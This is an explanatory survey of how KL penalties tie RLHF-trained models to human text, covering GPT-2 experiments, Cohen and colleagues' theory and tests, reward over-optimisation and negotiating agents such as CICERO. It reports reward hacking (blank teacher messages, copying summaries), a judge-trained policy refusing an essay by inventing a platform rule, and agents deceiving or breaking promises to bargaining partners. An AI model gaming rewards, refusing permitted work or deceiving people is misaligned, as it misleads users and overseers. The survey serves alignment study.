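The evidence from this episode has obvious gaps. The paper gives no samples or measurements from the run. The run also isn't a controlled comparison with the no-penalty run, which used the review classifier instead of human choices. The reward model seems to have learned the labelers' preferences well, but the policy was trained toward their opposite. This differs from a policy learning to deceive labelers, which would exploit their mistakes.

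Explicit text is also easy to recognise. The researchers suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have let a labeler halt the run. That implies labelers saw the explicit continuations during training and knew something was wrong. They would have no reason to halt a run over false text that they believed.

### Summaries that copied

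The summarisation experiments come closer to the problem of fooling a labeler. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using about 60,000 human choices for each dataset. They fixed β at 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news. The trained policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Some of the human summaries were poor; one Reddit user summarized several paragraphs about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But when the researchers read the summaries themselves, they thought that in general the human ones were accurate and captured the overall message better.

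OpenAI traced the disagreement to the way labelers worked. It had instructed them to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. A copied sentence is quicker to check against an article than a paraphrase, so labelers could work fastest by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

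Copying is a shortcut that people also take, and its base rates are known here. The table shows the share of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source, and how many of 30 summaries from each dataset the researchers judged accurate.

| Summaries | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.1% | 3.3% | not given | not given |
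| GPT-2 before training | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after RLHF | 71% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 tuned on human summaries | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same tuned model after RLHF | 6% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Before RLHF, GPT-2 copied 4% to 8% of its sentences. RLHF raised the odds that a sentence was copied about 64-fold for Reddit and 430-fold for news. The KL penalty did little to prevent this increase, as the arithmetic would suggest for a behaviour that was already that common and so well rewarded.

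Base rates alone can't explain the last two rows. Before RLHF, the model tuned on human-written summaries copied news sentences twice as often as plain GPT-2, but after RLHF it copied them less than a third as often as GPT-2 did. Its odds of copying only about doubled on both datasets. In the formula for the best policy, a lower multiplier at the same β means a smaller reward gap, so this policy's reward model may have favoured copying less strongly. Training may also have stopped further from the optimum, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

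The copying result may also be fragile. Hugging Face closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks but found the summarisation training brittle. Although the reward rose, the copying was difficult to reproduce. By then, part of OpenAI's original data had been lost or corrupted.

Copying happened to make the summaries more truthful, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The model tuned on human summaries wrote more like a person summarising, but it often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. Ziegler and colleagues describe such summaries as natural and plausible-looking but "often lies". Under the definition in *Truthful AI*, most of the false statements would count as errors rather than lies, because nothing had selected them for their benefits. Adding RLHF to that model made its summaries slightly more accurate, but labelers still preferred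 those from the model that only copied in 80% of Reddit cases and 74% of news cases.

These experiments contain no example of a policy that learned to deceive. On summaries, where false statements could have misled labelers, training made the model more accurate because the labelers' shortcut happened to favour true statements. If the labelers had relied on a confident tone or impressive detail instead, the same procedure could have rewarded invented facts.

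## Whether the tie to human text stops non-human behaviour

In the GPT-2 experiments, the policy wrote English with the penalty and word salad without it. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) dispute that the penalty prevents gibberish and other behaviour that no person would produce, a claim usually accepted even by people who doubt that it prevents lies. They argue that a capable policy can exploit the difference between people and the model of people that developers tie it to.

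### A person and a model of the person

Developers cannot compute the probability that a trusted person would write a given reply, so they use a model that predicts people. Training teaches this predictor to give a reasonable probability to whatever the person does, which keeps the divergence of the person from the predictor small. The KL penalty keeps the divergence of the policy from the predictor small, but neither the training nor the penalty limits the divergence of the policy from the person.

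Suppose a person never writes threatening emails, but the predictor assigns a probability of one in a thousand to each email being a threat. This error raises its training loss by only about 0.001 nats per email. A policy that copies the predictor exactly incurs no KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes writes threats and the person never does.

A good predictor should rarely make that mistake in familiar situations, because it has seen what people do there, but in a new situation it has to guess. A woman's behaviour so far may fit equally well the hypothesis that she always behaves sensibly and the hypothesis that she does so only until some particular event first occurs, and then does something odd. A Bayesian predictor, which weighs hypotheses by their prior plausibility and fit with the evidence, cannot rule out the second hypothesis before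 the event occurs. It also gives more weight to odd behaviour that is simple to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor. The predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit of program. If something unprecedented happens, then for any reward level below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level while its KL divergence from the predictor stays under a fixed limit. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward function and the target reward level. It does not depend on how well the trusted people behaved or how long the policy keeps acting.

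The proof adds a clause to each hypothesis about the person: once the event has occurred, she finds a high-reward policy and follows it. If the clause takes 100 bits, the new hypothesis starts with 2^−100 of the original's weight, and this ratio holds until the event because both hypotheses make the same predictions up to then. The predictor therefore gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least 2^−100, and switching to it adds at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, to the KL penalty. A real clause would probably be much longer, but its length adds to the penalty only once, so even a thousand nats is small per token for an agent that writes millions of tokens.

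More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that could trigger the switch, and the paper proves that this happens extraordinarily slowly. It compares the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which the paper assumes because a capable agent might secure it by taking control of its own reward. And no real language model bases its predictions on every possible program. The paper also does not recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure. A limit on that distance would let the policy shift probability towards whatever maximises the flawed reward, even if the reference were the trusted person. A finite KL divergence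 at least rules out anything that is impossible under the reference.

### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a 256-token written conversation with a student, played by the open language model Mixtral-8x7B. A classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The reference model was the pretrained version of Mixtral, so the policy was tied to something close to a pure model of web text.

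The team first tried the usual penalty with a constant β but could not find a workable value. Either the penalty stopped constraining the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy, or the policy never learned anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with empty messages too, and the classifier scored these as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the teacher could collect many of these scores in one conversation. It switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget on the same strategy and succeeded only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat teacher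 in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first blank turns. A blank turn is improbable in an ordinary conversation, but after several of them Mixtral predicts another, so each further one adds almost nothing to the divergence. In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, the share of blank turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Repetition should also reduce the divergence of other exploits. The estimate of 110 nats for GPT-2's word salad assumed every token had a 1% chance, but a third "easily" in a row is much more likely than that.

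The paper treats this silence as something people would not do. It guesses, without a count, that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with nothing in probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. That is the base rate at which a KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for a complete switch to the behaviour. But web text also contains transcripts with missing lines and badly copied pages, so Mixtral may have been predicting the web accurately. In that case the web is a poor guide to how teachers behave, and the penalty has the same flaw.

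The exploit was harmless, and it came from a few runs with a weak reward. The experiment also did not test one step of the theory, the claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe. Silence was probably close to the best strategy here, but it was simple for other reasons. Still, the experiment shows that a strict KL limit can permit a strange strategy if that strategy is simple and repetitive.

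### An imitator that asks for help

The paper proposes a pessimistic predictor as a remedy. The predictor keeps a shortlist of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign a threatening email probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and zero, the predictor assigns it zero.

A long enough shortlist very likely includes the true hypothesis. If it does, the predictor never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any limit on the policy's divergence from the predictor is then at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person, which removes the gap that the theorem relies on.

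The drawback is that these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 wherever the hypotheses disagree, and with the remaining probability the system does nothing and asks a person for help. The sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time is finite, so requests become rarer with experience, but the decline can be slow. If the probability of asking fell as one over the square root of the number of actions, the system would satisfy the guarantee and still ask for help 1% of the time after 10,000 actions.

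Nobody has built such a predictor for language, and the exact version cannot be computed in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also concede that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability. The guarantee is strongest for things the trusted person never does. If she sometimes tells white lies, the predictor may give them some probability, and a policy can then amplify them, as it can with an ordinary reference model.

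### When a tiny divergence buys unlimited reward

Even a perfect reference model would not fix the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* works out how little a trained model may need to diverge from the reference model to exploit those errors when they are heavy-tailed. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the share of replies scoring above a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

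For example, suppose a reference reply has a 1/*t*³ chance of scoring above *t*, and all the highest scores are errors. A policy could write exactly like the reference model except that one reply in 100,000 scored above a million. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only about 0.0003 nats. Aiming for even higher scores less often would give the same gain with less divergence. The gain in reward can therefore be arbitrarily large with almost no divergence, while users see no improvement.

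If the chance of a score above *t* were e^−*t*, which is not heavy-tailed, the same plan would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Each point of reward would require one nat, and the penalty would work as intended. The paper proves that if the errors are light-tailed like this and independent of a reply's true quality, and true quality has no ceiling, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

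Independence is a demanding condition. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad replies perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre replies, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve quality.

To find out which case is realistic, the researchers measured two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. One test on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average reply, and its probability under the chat model was around e^−1340. Writing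 it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

So the catastrophic case looks unlikely for reward models of that kind, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings and the models were small. The researchers also conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Ordinary over-optimisation does not need heavy tails. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of true scores and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy over-optimised in much the same way at every weight. The fall in true scores is evidence that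 the penalty failed to protect quality, but it does not show whether the text was gibberish or fluent flattery of the judge.

Part of the reason may be how the experiment's training algorithm, GRPO, computes the penalty. GRPO samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It usually includes the penalty in an approximate form, which is accurate when the policy and the reference nearly agree. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this form is much too weak when the policy produces something very strange. For output that is a million times as probable under the policy as under the reference, the correct penalty pulls back with a force proportional to ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. In GRPO's usual form, the force is one minus the inverse of the probability ratio, so it never exceeds 1 for output that has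 become more probable.

### Training with little or no penalty

DeepSeek used this form of GRPO for the models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with a β of 0.001. When the policy made an output more probable than the reference did, the penalty's pull toward the reference could therefore not exceed 0.001, while GRPO rescales rewards to a typical size of about 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. By the end of a 10,400-step run, the penalty tied the model to a copy of itself that was at most 400 steps old.

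*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for mathematics, drops the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) gives speed as the reason for removing it from reasoning training. Both reward results that can be checked, such as a correct final answer.

The results of removing it vary a good deal:

- *APO* (2025) trained models on reasoning about images. Without the penalty they improved faster at first, but later declined, and they did worse on general tests.
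- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed with no penalty, and a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this.
- *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable effect on training in a task that takes many turns.
- *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty preserved factual accuracy and calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched how often it was right, but reduced the gains in mathematics. A penalty that grows without limit for improbable tokens discourages new ways of reasoning as well as nonsense.

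*Scaling Up RL* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. The researchers kept the penalty and found it useful for stability, but they started from a model that could already reason coherently. They suggest the case for removing it applies mainly to pretrained models, which have more to learn. They also had to reset the reference model periodically, because the penalty otherwise came to dominate and slowed learning.

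According to Lambert, by 2026 developers of agents that use tools were mostly worried about a different kind of drift, between the software that generates text and the software that updates the model. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and over long tasks the differences destabilise training. Developers now ignore tokens where the gap is too large. This limits how far an update can move the policy from the model that wrote the text, but that model is a recent copy of the policy, so the method doesn't tie the policy to human writing.

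Without a tie, training against a learned judge can still produce very strange text. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, another policy trained with no penalty against a judge that reasoned before scoring. After about a thousand steps, it responded to a request for an essay on good habits by refusing, saying that platform policy forbade writing it. It then announced the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the 100-plus outputs they inspected.

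The trick also worked on other judges. GPT-4.1 gave this policy a score of about 90% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, above the scores of several much stronger models. Each sentence is readable, and people do invent rules to get out of work, but no person would answer every request this way. The exploit is therefore non-human, even though it consists largely of human-style lies. The researchers tested the KL penalty only with judges that did not reason, so it is unknown whether a strong penalty would have prevented this exploit.

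### Reasoning that people find hard to read

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Negotiating agents trained years earlier with rewards for results rather than wording had also drifted away from ordinary English.

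To reduce language mixing in the later R1 model, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. It could have raised β instead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance. If so, mixing languages helped the model slightly, and training may have reinforced it for that reason.

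There is little evidence about how far this drift goes, and some of it has proved unreliable. An earlier paper reported that R1 often produced illegible reasoning. The LessWrong post *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated its experiment on 100 difficult science questions, but ran the model through a different hosting company. The reasoning was almost always legible, with an average illegibility score of 2.3 and none above 5, and the model also answered more questions correctly. The first host had apparently been running R1 badly. The earlier paper's author replied that the criticism was convincing. The new result undercuts the evidence that R1 often reasons illegibly, but DeepSeek had deliberately made R1 readable, so the result does not show whether R1-Zero's reasoning is legible.

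Developers can also bring human text back in other ways. In its general training stage, *GLM-5* uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because optimising only on machine-written answers tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

### What keeps training close to its starting point

Models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty often stay close to where they started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, training the model to imitate supplied answers, it lost much more of its earlier ability for the same gain on those tasks.

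The difference arises because reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from examples it wrote itself. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it can reach 100% by keeping the successful attempts in their original proportions and dropping the rest. The result has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the original model, which is the smallest possible for a model that always succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward finds this nearest solution. An imitated answer may be just as correct but much further from anything the model would have written.

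To test whether learning from its own output keeps a model close to its starting point, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. Divergence from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot, closely in a small image-recognition task and less closely in language models. The researchers did not test the largest models. Even the nearest solution to a task can be far from the starting model if the task requires reasoning that the starting model almost never produced.

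The proof covers only pass-or-fail rewards, which helps to explain the GPT-2 results. If a checker wrongly passes some gibberish, the nearest solution keeps the same ratio of that gibberish to correct answers as before training. A graded score favours the highest-scoring replies over merely acceptable ones, and GPT-2's review classifier gave its highest scores to gibberish.

The tie to human text protects strongly against non-human exploits that consist of long, varied gibberish, but less against simple tricks that become probable once they have begun. When the reward is a learned score, the KL penalty can supply much of this protection, as experiments with GPT-2 showed. When answers can be checked, the penalty often adds little, because the reward is harder to fool and the model learns from text it was already fairly likely to write. DeepSeek did not trust a small penalty to control a learned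 score. In R1's final training stage, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

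## Negotiating agents trained on human bargaining and Diplomacy games

When an agent is rewarded for winning a negotiation, the most useful tricks are often ones people already use, such as overstating a cost or promising help that never arrives. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained two kinds of negotiating agent on records of human play and used those records to keep their behaviour human-like. The reward was points in a game instead of a person's rating, so an agent could earn points by deceit without a labeler making a mistake.

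### Haggling over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of paid online workers. Each pair had to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). The objects were worth 10 points in total to each person, but the two people valued them differently and could not see each other's values. A pair that failed to agree got no points.

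The team first trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, and in negotiations with people it averaged 4.7 points while they averaged 5.8. The team then had a copy of the network negotiate against the original, and used reinforcement learning to make the copy more likely to send messages that led to more points.

The team kept the copy's language human in two ways. They froze the practice partner, because updating both agents had made their language diverge from human language. They also made one supervised update after every four reinforcement updates, training the copy to predict the human dialogues again.

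Neither measure is a KL penalty. A supervised update penalises the agent for giving low probability to what people wrote, not for writing what people rarely would. If an agent switches half of its messages to some new habit and leaves the rest in their old proportions, its supervised loss rises by 0.6 to 0.7 nats per message, whether the habit is a bluff that people use 1% of the time or gibberish that they never write. The KL divergence would be about 1.6 nats for the bluff, but about 49 nats for gibberish with a base rate of e^−100. The supervised updates were therefore a weak defence against gibberish. The frozen partner probably did more, because it had been trained only on human bargaining and was unlikely to make concessions in response to gibberish.

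The researchers also tried choosing messages by their likely results, using best-of-N sampling. The agent wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score.

An agent that combined this method with reinforcement learning produced the paper's example of deception. The two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, and the ball and each hat were worth 2 points. The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person 6.

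The agent asked for four books that were worthless to it, so that it could later give them up as if making a concession. It made no false statement. The only false statement came from the person and was about the ball, which was in fact worth 2 points to them. The agent's opening request still fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception if it led the person to believe that the agent valued the books, and they gave up the hats as a result. One dialogue cannot establish that, because the person might have settled for 6 points anyway.

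Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of this tactic but did not count them. They also remarked, again without a count, that people in the training data were "generally honest", so the imitator would likely assign a deceptive message a low probability, even though the message might earn a high reward. If they are right, the wording and a few examples came from the human data, and the pursuit of points made the tactic common.

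Choosing among ten candidates can have this effect even when the tactic is rare. If the agent feigns interest in a worthless object in only 1% of candidate messages, at least one of the ten will use the tactic in almost 10% of turns. Reinforcement learning can also make the tactic more common among the candidates. It did so without moving the agent far from human language, as the agent's average cross-entropy loss on human messages rose by only about 0.07 nats per token.

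Other tactics exploited the frozen partner's limitations. The agent often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, so the imitator's training data contained few examples of haggling after them. People found the habit frustrating. The agent also repeated the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitator than on people. It scored 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2, but only 4.6 to 4.2 against people. It reached agreement with people in 57% of negotiations, compared with 77% for the imitator.

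### Planning close to human play

Meta's later agents used an explicit KL penalty. They played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, write their orders and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to win, but promises aren't binding and only one player can win outright.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) began with a version of the game that has no messages. They trained an imitation policy to predict the orders a person would give, and then introduced a planning method called piKL. For player *i*, it looks for a policy that maximises

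$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here *u* is the player's expected value from the game, π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, and τ is the imitation policy. The weight λ has the same role as β in RLHF, and the best policy has the same form as in RLHF. But piKL applies the penalty while planning each turn, without retraining the imitation policy.

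The researchers compared several values of λ by how well the planner predicted human orders and how well it scored.

| λ | Prediction of human orders | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | High | Weak |
| 0.1 | About as good as imitation | 1.4 times imitation's score |
| 0.001 | About 6% better than with no penalty | About 5% better than with no penalty |
| 0 (no penalty) | Low | Strong |

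A small penalty thus made the agent score higher and play more like people. The opponents in these tests were copies of the imitation policy, and an agent that follows human conventions can cooperate better with players who share them.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), extended the method to agents that learned by playing against themselves. Without the penalty, such agents moved away from human play during training, even when they started from an imitation policy. One agent trained with no human data ranked 32nd of 43 in a tournament with people, though the same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game. Two agents trained with the penalty, both called Diplodocus, ranked first and third. The margins of error were wide, but three expert players who judged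 the games blind each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

These results are good evidence that a tie to human play preserves conventions that partners rely on. They are weaker evidence about betrayal, which is one of the conventions of Diplomacy. If the game's value is a share of the final score between 0 and 1, a gain of one percentage point multiplies a move's odds by only 1.1 when λ is 0.1, but by about 22,000 when λ is 0.001. At the lower λ, the penalty mostly affects the choice between moves of nearly equal value and rules out moves that people almost never make. A profitable attack on an ally, which people make fairly often, would remain attractive.

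### How CICERO chose its moves and its words

CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, could also negotiate in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it averaged 25.8% of the final score across 40 games in an online league, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The researchers did not explicitly tell these opponents that they were facing an AI.

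CICERO predicted the other players' moves by running piKL with an imitation policy conditioned on the conversation so far. It then chose the orders with the highest sum of expected value and λ times the logarithm of their probability under the imitation policy. Here λ was 0.003, lower than in its predictions of other players, so CICERO could depart more from human play when doing so had a higher expected value.

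This penalty also gave CICERO's promises some weight in its choice of orders. People often do what they have just agreed to do, so the imitation policy should give more probability to orders that match the conversation. Suppose that, after CICERO promises to support an ally, the imitation policy gives support a 95% probability and an attack 5%. The penalty then puts the attack at a disadvantage of 0.003 × ln 19, or about 0.009. If values again run from 0 to 1, CICERO would break the promise for one extra percentage point of the final score. Bakhtin and colleagues add that CICERO did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game, so its planning largely ignored the later harm from losing an ally's trust.

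CICERO's messages came from a language model that the team had pretrained on internet text and then trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 Diplomacy games played on a website. The model learned only to imitate these messages, with no reward for winning, so there was no KL penalty on its words. The planner steered it by supplying intents, sets of orders for CICERO and the player it was addressing. Given an intent to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, the model might ask Austria for support there.

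*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses twelve other Diplomacy games in which human players marked their own messages as true or false. They marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%, which is about the base rate of the exaggerated claim in the sleep remedy example. Lies are presumably much more common just before a betrayal than in an ordinary exchange between allies.

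Meta took several steps to stop CICERO from copying this behaviour. To teach the language model to follow intents, Meta had to label each human message with matching orders. The sender's actual orders would have been misleading whenever the sender lied, so the researchers inferred the orders with a separate model, trained only on exchanges that a lie detector had classed as truthful. If a player falsely promised to support a move into Belgium, the label would ideally be an order to support that move. The language model still learned from the liar's words, but it learned to write them when the plan was to keep the promise.

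During play, the planner gave the language model the orders CICERO intended at that moment. A filter then removed messages that made those orders seem less likely. In tests, the filter caught 65% of the messages that experts marked as inconsistent with the plan.

These measures covered only part of what honesty requires. The orders for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from CICERO's own planning, so CICERO might promise a move for next year that it had not planned. Another filter removed messages that reduced CICERO's expected value, partly to stop it from telling a player about an attack it was planning against them. Keeping an attack secret is sensible play, but withholding information can also be deceptive under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

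The researchers also found that hostile plans could take the language model outside its training data, because people rarely tell a victim honestly about a planned attack. Staying close to human text therefore makes honesty harder in that situation.

### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Meta's researchers said they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception* after reading transcripts of its games. They also quoted a CICERO developer's claim that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

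In one example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England seemed convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In a different game, CICERO played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

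CICERO also made a false statement unrelated to orders. After its computers failed for ten minutes during a game, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Meta's account, MetaAI_Official, explained CICERO's broken promises by writing that CICERO might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". The two sides are partly talking about different things. Meta's statement concerns CICERO's plan at the time of a message, while Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth, which does not require an intention. An agent could meet both descriptions if it offered an alliance every turn, planning to keep it, but dropped it whenever a better option appeared.

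The examples also have different origins. The excuse about the girlfriend almost certainly came from the human data, since the planner handled only orders on the map. People make such excuses when they leave a game, and if a person had written this one, it might well have been true. The broken agreements seem to have depended on both the human data and the goal. The language model supplied friendly proposals like those people write, and the planner abandoned the agreements when it found higher-value orders.

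The source of the deception is harder to identify in the North Sea case. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. But CICERO recalculated its intents each time it sent or received a message, and a list of planned orders cannot fully express a promise about what it would do if someone else invaded. Its filter also missed some messages that contradicted the plan. The transcript shows that England received a false assurance, but one would need the intents behind each message to tell whether CICERO's planner chose the deception.

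Selected transcripts also cannot show how often CICERO deceived people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining seats. This time the people knew that AI players were taking part. The researchers used a program to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the orders that followed.

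| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Messages the recipient believed to be lies |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | not applicable |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 7.1% |

By this count, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since recipients correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages between people. Players also became good at recognising CICERO during a game, which may have made them more suspicious of it.

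Only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed almost 30% of the real ones. It could detect promises about specific moves, but not false offers of alliance or invented excuses. Human players marked about 4% of their messages as deliberate lies, but CICERO could not label its own messages, so their rates of lying cannot be compared directly. The best available evidence is that CICERO broke specific promises less often than people did, which suggests that Meta's measures reduced dishonesty without removing it.

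Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that CICERO's victories did not come from skilful talk. It won 20 of the 24 games, but only 11% of its attempts to persuade a person to change their orders succeeded, compared with 21% of people's attempts to persuade one another. In separate games between copies of CICERO, being able to exchange messages made little difference to the number of territories they held. Deceiving other players may have helped CICERO less than playing good moves.

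### Current models at the bargaining table

Today's language models will mislead a bargaining partner even when they have had no special training in negotiation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, trade everyday goods such as rice and soap. Each model played both buyer and seller. The instructions gave it a role, a short description of its circumstances, and the most it should pay or the least it should accept, but did not tell it to lie.

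GPT-5.2 was then given the conversations and both limits, and rated honesty from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side at one's own expense. A score of 2 meant withholding unfavourable information without misleading anyone. When one agent was given both limits and the other only its own, the first averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model, which corresponds to claims that mislead without quite being lies. Some agents made false claims, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that said it could not accept less than $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its limit was $1.32.

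Misleading claims of this kind did not bring better deals. The less-informed side usually took more than half of the available gain, apparently because it opened with an ambitious offer and the better-informed side moved towards it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that models could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers.

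Other experiments point the same way:

- *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented offers from other parties to strengthen their position, most often OpenAI's o4-mini.
- In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), the rate of deception was above 84% when the instructions did not mention it. Explicit permission to deceive led to more fabrication but not to more wins in single-round contests.
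- In a game about sharing natural resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents announced with what they did next. Their actions contradicted 44% of announcements when the rules gave no permission to lie, and 65% when they did.

The last figures include threats that an agent did not carry out, and some of the contradictions may be changes of plan, as Meta said of CICERO. Even so, these models do not need a reward for profit to mislead people. The deception often gained them nothing, so it looks more like an imitation of how people haggle than a calculated strategy. It could also come from training after pretraining, which all of these models had been through, and none of the experiments compared them with their pretrained versions.

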